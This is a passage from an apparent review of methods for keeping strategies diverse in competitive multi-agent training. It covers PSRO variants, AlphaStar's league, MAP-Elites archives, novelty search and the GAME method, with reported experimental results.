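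Ignoring weaknesses can also make the search miss a better strategy. Perez Nieves and colleagues give an example in which a fourth throw beats rock, paper and scissors, but by only 0.4 points instead of the usual 1. Once the population has the three ordinary throws, the method trains rock against an equal mix of rock and scissors. Against that mix, rock averages 0.5 and the fourth throw only 0.4, so the best response is another rock. The same happens with paper and scissors, and the search ends without finding the fourth throw. Ordinary PSRO would find it at once, because it would train against an even mix of all three, where the ordinary throws average zero and the fourth averages 0.4.

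### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level in StarCraft II in 2019, had main agents, which were the intended product, and other agents whose role was to challenge them. The main agents trained partly against themselves and partly through prioritised fictitious self-play, which selects past opponents more often if they are harder to beat. An opponent that a main agent beats 95% of the time would rarely appear, while one that it beats 30% of the time would appear often.

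Two kinds of exploiter supplied new challenges. Main exploiters looked for flaws in the main agents, and league exploiters looked for strategies that the whole league handled badly. DeepMind regularly reset exploiters to a network that had learned from human games, and stored frozen copies of them as future opponents.

Like the attacker that beat KataGo, an exploiter can be useful without being a good all-round player. Much of the league's variety was therefore meant as training material. Perez Nieves and colleagues also point out that overcoming weaknesses mattered more than amplifying strengths in training StarCraft agents, which is the opposite of the idea behind rectified training. The main agents' success is good evidence that varied opponents help, but it doesn't show whether the main agents themselves stayed different.

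### Who plays whom

Garnelo and colleagues studied the effect of matchmaking more directly, in populations whose members all learn at the same time. They represent each arrangement as an interaction graph, which sets how much each agent learns from games against each other agent. Links can be one-way, so that A learns from its games with B while B learns only from its games with C.

In a small cyclic game with three good strategies, 15 agents trained against the whole population and another 15 trained only against themselves. The agents that trained against the whole population moved from strategy to strategy together because they all had the same objective, while those that trained only against themselves moved independently.

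They then compared nine graphs, using populations of four agents. In the simple cyclic games, one-way cycles encouraged agents to specialise and kept the population more varied. Symmetric graphs tended to make all agents adopt the same strategy. In some of the varied populations, individual agents still cycled, but they switched one at a time, so the population as a whole still covered every good strategy. For each graph, the diversity results come from the ten most diverse of 15 populations, so the typical population was less varied than these results suggest.

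The ranking was different in StarCraft II. Garnelo and colleagues used AlphaStar's network design and pretraining, but with only four agents, one map and one of the game's three races, and without exploiters or stored past versions of the agents.

| Who trains against whom | Best agent's win rate against test opponents | Unit types the population built | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone against everyone | 47% | 89% | 39% |
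| One-way cycle, plus an agent that trains against everyone | 46% | 74% | 29% |
| One-way cycle | 30% | 74% | 12% |
| Rectified training | 43% | 63% | 3% |
| Each against its own past | 44% | 53% | 0% |

The diversity score compares the two most similar agents in the population. It takes the unit on which they differ most and squares the difference in how often they build it. A score of 39% means even the most similar pair differed by about 62 percentage points on some unit. A score of zero means at least two agents built almost the same units, though the other two may have been different.

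Training everyone against everyone produced the most varied population in StarCraft but uniform populations in the simple games. A shared objective makes agents converge only if they all find the same way to meet it. StarCraft may offer enough good strategies for agents to settle on different ones, whereas in the simple games all the agents followed the same short cycle. Rectified training failed because the population collapsed to a single agent and couldn't recover.

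More diverse populations didn't consistently play better. The self-play population had a diversity score of zero and a win rate of 44%, while the one-way cycle was more diverse but won only 30%. The table gives no margins of error, and the win rates between 43% and 47% are too close to rank. Every population faced at least one test opponent that none of its agents beat.

### Adding a bonus for being different

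A diversity bonus changes what the new agent is trying to achieve in step 3 of PSRO. Instead of looking only for the best result, training looks for the strategy *π* that maximises

*u*(*π*, *σ*) + *λD*(*π*),

where *u* is the agent's average result against the opponents' mixture *σ*, *D* is how much it adds to the population's diversity and *λ* is the weight of the bonus. With *λ* = 0, this is ordinary PSRO.

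The weight can completely change which agent wins. Here are three invented candidates:

| Candidate | Average result | Diversity added | Score, *λ* = 0.1 | Score, *λ* = 0.5 | Score, *λ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong but familiar | 0.3 | 0.2 | **0.32** | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Fairly good and new | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.19 | **0.55** | 1.00 |
| Bad in a very new way | −0.5 | 2.0 | −0.30 | 0.50 | **1.50** |

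Researchers disagree about what *D* should be. Perez Nieves and colleagues use expected cardinality, which depends on the agents' results. Liu, Jia and colleagues use two bonuses, one for results outside the range the population can already produce and one for unfamiliar behaviour. Yao and colleagues reward only behaviour. Their new agent earns a bonus in each situation for choosing actions unlike those of the most similar mixture of existing agents. Finding that mixture exactly would take a lot of computation, so they sample some mixtures and use the closest.

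A bonus for new results can also reward losing, so Liu, Jia and colleagues first train the agent to win and behave differently, and only then add the bonus.

An older method, smooth fictitious play, rewards each agent for acting more randomly, which is a different goal from making agents differ from one another. In rock-paper-scissors, a large enough reward for randomness would make all the agents play the same way, choosing each move equally often.

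### Does the bonus lower exploitability?

Perez Nieves and colleagues tested their bonus on payoff matrices from 28 real games. One matrix contained the results of 888 StarCraft agents from AlphaStar. Their method approached zero exploitability with a population of fewer than 50, while the other methods levelled off. Across the 28 games, it did at least as well as existing forms of PSRO, and its exploitability came close to zero in almost all of them. But the 888 agents already existed, so this test shows how efficiently a method can cover a known set of strategies, not whether a bonus helps training discover new ones.

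Liu, Jia and colleagues used a game in which each strategy is a point on a plane with several humps arranged in a ring. The humps beat one another in cycles, so a good population has to cover them all. They added their bonuses to Pipeline PSRO, which trains several best responses in parallel. The last column shows the average result each population's safest mixture could guarantee against the strongest opponents the researchers tried, so values closer to zero are better.

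| Method | Exploitability | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|
| PSRO | 0.547 | −0.546 |
| Rectified training | 0.549 | −0.546 |
| Pipeline PSRO, no bonus | 0.132 | −0.125 |
| Expected-cardinality bonus | 0.132 | −0.123 |
| Pipeline PSRO, bonus for results | 0.138 | −0.124 |
| Pipeline PSRO, bonus for behaviour | 0.411 | −0.126 |
| Pipeline PSRO, both bonuses | 0.133 | −0.122 |

Almost all the improvement over PSRO came without a diversity bonus. Adding both bonuses to Pipeline PSRO left exploitability unchanged and improved the guaranteed result by only 0.003.

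The bonus for behaving differently tripled exploitability but hardly affected the guaranteed result. The population's strategies could therefore still be combined into a safe mixture, but the equilibrium of its own payoff matrix was a much worse mixture. This matters in practice because PSRO normally uses that equilibrium as its final strategy.

The results were better in a simulated 11-a-side football game. Agents trained with both bonuses won an average of 60% of their matches against agents trained with the other methods, and they had the largest goal difference against the game's built-in opponents.

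Yao and colleagues found larger benefits on their own version of the game with humps, where exploitability fell from 0.409 with no bonus to 0.017 with the best bonus weight. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table above, because the two versions have different payoffs. In Goofspiel, agents trained with the bonus won 58% of games against agents trained with PSRO, 63% against Pipeline PSRO and 64% against rectified training.

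They also varied the weight in Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards.

| Weight of the bonus | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.590 |
| 0.1 | 0.403 |
| 0.5 | 0.356 |
| 1 | 0.398 |
| 2 | 0.412 |
| 5 | 0.664 |

Bonus weights from 0.1 to 2 helped considerably, but a weight of 5 was worse than no bonus. The game with humps was less sensitive to the weight, with an exploitability of 0.082 even at 50. Yao and colleagues offer no general rule for choosing the weight. Their main experiments used 0.1 for Leduc poker, 0.85 for the AlphaStar matrix and 1.9 for the game with humps.

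Finding a good weight for the bonus may take more computing time than calculating the bonus itself. In Leduc poker, calculating the bonus took 7.9% of the computing time, compared with 59.9% for training the agents and 31.3% for filling in the payoff matrix. Testing six weights three times each took 18 complete runs.

The matrix also takes more computation to fill in as the population grows. A population of 50 has 1,225 pairs to test, and one of 100 has 4,950. Comparisons that count only training, like Balduzzi and colleagues', leave this computation out.

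### Choosing agents by how much safer they make the population

Ordinary PSRO chooses what to train against using only the results of games between agents it already has. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any rule limited in this way, there is a game with *N* strategies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. In some of these games with 100 strategies, a rule with access to the whole game would need three rounds instead of 99.

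Their method, Global PSRO, generates several candidates and tests what each would do for the population:

1. It creates a set of opponent mixtures, one by a standard rule and the rest at random.
2. It trains a response to each mixture. A single neural network produces all the responses, which saves computation.
3. It adds each candidate to the population in turn and estimates the population exploitability that would result. This involves training an opponent to attack the enlarged population's safest mixture.
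4. It keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent that attacked it.

Varied practice still matters here, because different mixtures can produce different candidates. But a candidate gets no credit in step 4 for being different unless it makes the population safer.

Zhang and colleagues compared Global PSRO with other methods on the full 13-card version of Goofspiel, giving each the same amount of play. Global PSRO finished with an estimated population exploitability of 0.046, compared with 0.132 for the next-best method. The estimates are noisy, since Global PSRO's rose from 0.056 to 0.084 partway through even though adding agents can never increase the true value. Its final lead is still larger than that error.

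In the same experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran PSRO with and without Yao and colleagues' bonus for four kinds of opponent mixture. One of these, AlphaRank, weights agents according to a graph of who beats whom. Lower values are better.

| Opponent mixture | 19 million steps, no bonus | 19 million steps, bonus | 154 million steps, no bonus | 154 million steps, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.579 | 0.670 | 0.193 | 0.211 |
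| AlphaRank | 0.459 | 0.599 | 0.178 | 0.160 |
| Even mixture | 0.500 | 0.554 | 0.230 | 0.149 |
| Projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.739 | 0.366 | 0.309 |

Early on, the bonus made the population easier to exploit with all four mixtures. By the end, it had helped with three of them, though only the last two improvements are clearly larger than the variation between runs. A bonus may therefore look harmful in a short experiment but help in a longer one.

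Zhang and colleagues also tested Global PSRO with parts removed. Performance fell most when they generated only one candidate or chose among the candidates at random. Adding a small diversity bonus to the training of candidates helped noticeably in Leduc poker, but gains elsewhere were small or inconsistent. Selecting the right candidate to add seems to have mattered more than making the candidates more unusual.

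None of this guarantees that the final agents will be different. Once a population has a dominant agent, such as the dynamite player, adding more agents cannot improve the population's score.

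## Do archives and niches keep different strategies alive?

Archives and niches can keep different strategies alive by making agents compete for survival only with agents like themselves. But they protect only the differences they measure, and a varied collection may still contain no strategy that beats a particular opponent.

### Competing only with similar agents

A niche is a group of agents that can replace one another but not agents outside the group. In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) give the example of wanting both fast ants and fast cheetahs. If ants had to outrun cheetahs to survive, there would be no ants. Fitness sharing is a softer form of niching, because similar agents lower one another's scores without directly replacing one another.

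MAP-Elites, the archive in the Core War experiments, gives each niche a single place. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe how it works. The user picks a measure of performance and a few dimensions of behaviour, then divides those dimensions into cells. After filling some cells with random agents, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Choose an occupied cell at random and copy its agent.
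2. Mutate the copy.
3. Measure the new agent's performance and its behaviour, which determines its cell.
4. Keep the new agent if its cell is empty or if it outperforms the agent already there, which it then replaces. Otherwise, discard it.

Suppose we want predators that catch as many of a fixed set of prey as possible. The four cells cover the combinations of speed (slow or fast) and tactic (chase or ambush). The percentages in this invented example are the shares of prey caught.

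| New agent | Slow chaser | Fast chaser | Slow ambusher | Fast ambusher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 30% | 60% | empty | empty |
| Slow ambusher, 10%, from the slow chaser | 30% | 60% | **10%** | empty |
| Fast chaser, 50%, from the fast chaser | 30% | 60% | 10% | empty |
| Fast ambusher, 80%, from the slow ambusher | 30% | 60% | 10% | **80%** |
| Fast chaser, 70%, from the fast ambusher | 30% | **70%** | 10% | 80% |

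A search that kept only the two best predators would have discarded the slow ambusher at once and lost this route to the best predator. The archive kept the ambusher because no other slow ambusher was better.

In the last row, the fast chaser improves through a mutation of an agent from another cell. Mouret and Clune call this "goal switching" and cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did. The Core War champions were also weaker without their archive.

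### How changing opponents eliminate good strategies

The prey in this example never change, but opponents that do change can eliminate a strategy that is as good as those that survive. *A Multimodal Problem for Competitive Coevolution* (Hingston, Ranjeet and colleagues, 2012) introduces a game with five equally good strategies to study this problem.

Each strategy is a position on a circle of length 1, which is divided into five equal intervals. Against opponents in three of the intervals, a player scores 1 if it is further from the middle of its own interval than its opponent is from the middle of theirs, and against opponents in the other two, it scores 1 if it is closer. The three intervals depend on which interval the player is in. Against random opponents, a player at the edge of an interval averages 0.6 and one in the middle averages 0.4. The five best positions are therefore the boundaries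 between intervals.

The table applies these rules to five agents close to the five boundaries.

| Agent's position | Average against random opponents | All opponents at 0.05 | All opponents at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.58 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.21 | 0.58 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.41 | 0.58 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.61 | 0.58 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.81 | 0.58 | 1 | 0 |

If parents reproduce in proportion to their scores, the agents at 0.21 and 0.61 leave no offspring while the opponents are at 0.05. If the opponents then move to 0.25, the agents at 0.41 and 0.81 disappear too. Only one of the five strategies is then left, although all five are equally good against random opponents.

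Hingston and colleagues tried to prevent such losses with fitness sharing. They divided each agent's score by the number of agents near it on the circle, counting closer ones more heavily. They call this competitive fitness sharing, but it is the older, distance-based kind. Sharing can't help an agent that scores zero, but it can stop the opponents from gathering in one place. All five strategies do equally well against evenly spread opponents.

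The experiment compared four versions of the algorithm: one with sharing, one with a hall of fame, one with both, and one with neither. Each version ran 60 times at each of 40 mutation rates, with a population of 50 agents evolving for 300 generations. When the mutation rate was low, the two versions with sharing found the most good positions. The hall of fame alone produced the least varied populations, although it improved the agents' results against strong opponents. Combining it with sharing gave the best results for both variety and performance against strong opponents.

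Raising the mutation rate also increased variety in the populations that did not use sharing. Above about 35%, however, all four versions were equally bad at finding the five positions, with their agents scattered around the circle instead of gathered at the good positions.

Sharing had an unusual advantage here. After preliminary tests, Hingston and colleagues had agents share if they were within 0.2 of each other, which is exactly the distance between neighbouring good positions. A designer who doesn't know where the good strategies are can't easily choose such a suitable distance.

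### Rewarding new behaviour

Novelty search rewards agents for behaving differently from current and past agents, whether or not they win. An agent's score is its average distance from the *k* agents most like it. Suppose four agents' behaviours measure 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 on some scale, and *k* is 2. The agent at 0.9 scores (0.6 + 0.7)/2 = 0.65, while the one at 0.2 scores 0.1.

Rewarding novelty can work better than rewarding progress when progress is misleading, as in a maze where the path that seems to lead to the exit is a dead end. Lehman and Stanley (2011) found in *Abandoning Objectives* that novelty search clearly outperformed searching directly for the goal in maze navigation and two-legged walking.

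Novelty search is riskier in competitive co-evolution, where each side needs opponents that are trying to win. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2014) tested it on simulated predator and prey robots in a square arena, where the prey had to avoid capture for 100 seconds. Four numbers described each robot's behaviour: the length of the chase and the robot's average speed, distance from the other robot and distance from the nearest wall.

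The experiment compared selecting robots for winning, for novelty and for a mixture of the two. In the mixture, robots with above-median success received their novelty score and the rest received zero. Each method ran 30 times with populations of 200. The methods were compared by testing their robots against the best opponents from all the runs. The last two columns show how evenly each run explored the kinds of behaviour that can succeed, with higher scores for more even exploration.

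| What selection rewarded | Best predator's captures | Best prey's escapes | Exploration, predators | Exploration, prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning, both sides | 88% | 50% | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Novelty, both sides | 87% | 37% | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Novelty for predators, winning for prey | 88% | 42% | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Winning for predators, novelty for prey | 92% | 46% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Mixture, both sides | 91% | 48% | 0.70 | 0.59 |

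When selection rewarded only winning, 23 of the 30 runs converged on predators that chased at full speed. Two other styles, waiting by a wall and turning on the spot until the prey came near, were about as good, but only one run explored them. These runs used a hall of fame, so training against past champions did not prevent convergence.

Rewarding both sides only for novelty produced the weakest prey, because much of the search went into behaviour that didn't work. Rewarding one side for novelty and the other for winning worked better. The novelty-seeking robots then explored more of the successful behaviours, even though nothing rewarded them for winning. But their variety had little effect on their opponents. Prey selected for winning explored about as narrowly against novelty-seeking predators as against ordinary ones.

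The mixture was the best method overall, but its prey were no better than those produced by selection for winning. The most effective prey behaved very similarly under every method, circling the arena at full speed, so their similarity may have done no harm.

These scores measure the strategies a run discovered, which may differ from those it kept. Gomes and colleagues measured exploration using the top robot from each generation, so a population that switched completely from chasing to waiting could score as well as one that contained both kinds of predator throughout.

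### Who chooses the dimensions?

In MAP-Elites and in Gomes and colleagues' version of novelty search, a person decides which differences count. For example, if the four numbers had not included the distance from the wall, a predator that waits by a wall might have looked much like one that waits in the open.

Dharna and colleagues use a language model to decide whether a strategy is new. Their method, quality-diversity self-play, keeps an archive of programs for each side of a game. GPT-4o sees a program from each side, the result of their match and some similar programs, then writes a new program for one side. The system uses embeddings to find the most similar programs in the archive, and GPT-4o judges whether the new program is really different from them. If it is, it joins the archive; otherwise, it competes with the most similar one for that program's place.

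They tested the method on a game of tag in which the pursuer is faster but can turn only in wide circles. Every run began with one simple program per side and continued until there were 250. They compared the method with three alternatives: seeking only novelty, improving a single program per side, and repeatedly asking for a new program without reporting any results. They ran each version three times.

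Dharna and colleagues measured variety by placing the programs' embeddings on a map with 625 cells. Quality-diversity self-play and the novelty-only version filled significantly more cells than the other two. They also calculated a QD-score, which averages the best performance found in each cell and counts empty cells as zero. Quality-diversity self-play had the highest QD-score on both sides, but its lead was statistically significant only for the evaders.

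The archive did not clearly produce better champions. A tournament between the best programs from each method showed no significant difference, and the top-rated evader came from the version that improved a single program. With only three runs per version, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

The map also compares code, which can stay varied while behaviour converges, as in Core War. Dharna and colleagues plotted chases, some of which follow very different paths, but they did not measure how much behaviour varied across the whole archive. They acknowledge that the method can separate only strategies that the language model and the embedding can tell apart.

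### Scores that go stale

An archive's scores can become misleading when opponents change. Suppose the fast ambusher that once caught 80% of prey now catches only 20%, because the prey have learned to avoid predators that stand still. A new fast ambusher that catches 40% of today's prey would be better, but MAP-Elites would reject it because its score is lower than the recorded 80%.

Even if scores stay accurate for a fixed set of opponents, the strategies may work only against that set. In Li and colleagues' capture-the-flag experiment, ShinkaEvolve did much worse against unfamiliar opponents. The system evolves programs in separate groups, called islands, and rejects new programs that are too similar to existing ones, but these protections did not make up for a fixed set of opponents.

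When a new program competes with its nearest neighbour in quality-diversity self-play, both play against the current opposing archive, which updates the neighbour's score. But a program that no similar newcomer challenges keeps its place without being tested again.

*Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (Anne, Syrkis and colleagues, 2025) describes GAME, a method that avoids comparing scores from different opponents. GAME evolves the two sides in turn. While one side evolves, its opponents stay fixed, and each opponent has its own small archive. An agent can replace another only if the two behave similarly and faced the same opponent. GAME then picks a varied set of good agents to serve as fixed opponents for the other side.

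GAME also avoids hand-chosen dimensions. It uses an image model called CLIP to turn video frames of each contest into a list of numbers, and treats contests with similar lists as similar behaviour. The cells shift during the search to cover whatever behaviour appears.

The main test of GAME was a battle game between two armies, each controlled by an evolved set of rules. In each generation, one side evolved against 100 fixed opponents and kept an archive of up to 25 agents for each opponent, so it could have 2,500 agents. Testing all of them against 100 new opponents would take 250,000 battles. GAME instead retests only the 100 agents it had picked as opponents for the other side and clears the rest from the archives. This keeps the scores current, but it discards up to 96% of a side's agents each time that side starts evolving again.

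Anne and colleagues ran each version three times for 20 generations. They counted a strategy as new if it ranked its opponents differently from every strategy in the previous generation. Under GAME, about 60% of the selected strategies were still new at the end. When each opponent's archive held only one agent, almost none were. The niches therefore kept new strategies appearing, but the best agents from GAME were not significantly stronger than those from the version without niches.

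They also compared GAME with searches against opponents that never changed. In a wrestling game between soft robots, the search against fixed opponents covered slightly more kinds of behaviour (42.5% of the cells, compared with 38.8% for GAME), but GAME's best robots were significantly stronger. The fixed opponents were random and many were slow, so robots had little to gain from being much faster than them.

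The results were similar for decks evolved for a card game based on Hearthstone. The ordinary search covered 62% to 72% of the cells and GAME covered 27% to 38%. GAME's best decks were significantly stronger in seven of ten comparisons and about as strong in the other three, so the more varied archive was not the stronger one in either game. The gap in coverage is partly due to the design, since the ordinary search could use all 1,000 cells for one opponent, while GAME had only 20 cells for each of 50 opponents.

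### Many ways to win, or one robust winner?

The card game also shows that decks can differ along an archive's dimensions and still be alike in an important way. The archive's two dimensions were the average cost of a deck's cards and how much the costs varied. Every deck that GAME evolved contained at least 26 minion cards out of 30, although minions made up only 65% of the available cards. Anne and colleagues attribute this to the simple program that played the decks, which ignored combinations of cards. The archive could not correct this because a deck's place in it did not depend on how the deck played.

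Dimensions based on video have a similar weakness. In the wrestling game, one of five groups of similar body shapes had disappeared from one side by the last generation, because GAME protects robots that look different in motion, which doesn't always mean they have different bodies.

*Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) therefore changes how GAME picks the opponents for the next generation. In the new method, Ranking, every agent in the archives plays all the previous opponents. Ranking then groups agents by the order in which they rank those opponents, from easiest to hardest, and takes the agent with the best average result from each group. This groups cats by which mice they find easier or harder to catch, regardless of how the cats look or move.

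They compared Ranking with the original method and with random choice in three games. They ran each version 20 times per game. Each run had 1.5 million contests and ended with 50 selected agents per side. The table gives typical results for the cats in a cat-and-mouse game much like Dharna and colleagues' game of tag. In the last two rows, a score above 0.5 means the cat caught the mouse.

| | Original method | Random choice | Ranking |
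|---|---|---|---|
| Share of mice that the best single cat caught | 42% | 40% | 57% |
| Best score that any single cat could guarantee against every mouse | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Score against the hardest mouse, using the best cat for each mouse | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.81 |

No single cat caught every mouse under any method. But with Ranking, for every mouse, the 50 cats typically included at least one that could catch it, and even the hardest mouse lasted less than 40% of the time limit. The original method typically left at least one mouse that none of its 50 cats could catch, and it did no better than random choice.

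In Core War, each round used its archive to find one robust champion that could survive against all the previous ones. GAME instead looks for many ways to win. It keeps a set of specialists that together can do what no single agent does, as long as we can tell which specialist to use.

More varied sets of agents did not always contain better specialists. Anne and colleagues also measured how many kinds of challenge each set posed to its opponents. In a game with two pursuers and two evaders, the pursuers from random choice covered 55% of these kinds and those from Ranking covered 52%. Yet the typical Ranking set could catch both members of every evading pair, while the typical random set could not.

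Ranking requires 50,000 extra contests per generation, so Anne and colleagues gave the other methods longer searches to compensate. They also used Ranking to choose the final 50 agents in every version, to check that its advantage didn't come only from a more careful final selection. The version that had used Ranking throughout still did best.

Even these sets contained few distinct strengths. Under the original method, one mouse could typically escape all 50 cats, and under Ranking, it typically took only two mice for every cat to fail to catch at least one of them. Anne and colleagues suggest that the games, or the small neural networks that played them, may not allow many different ways to win.
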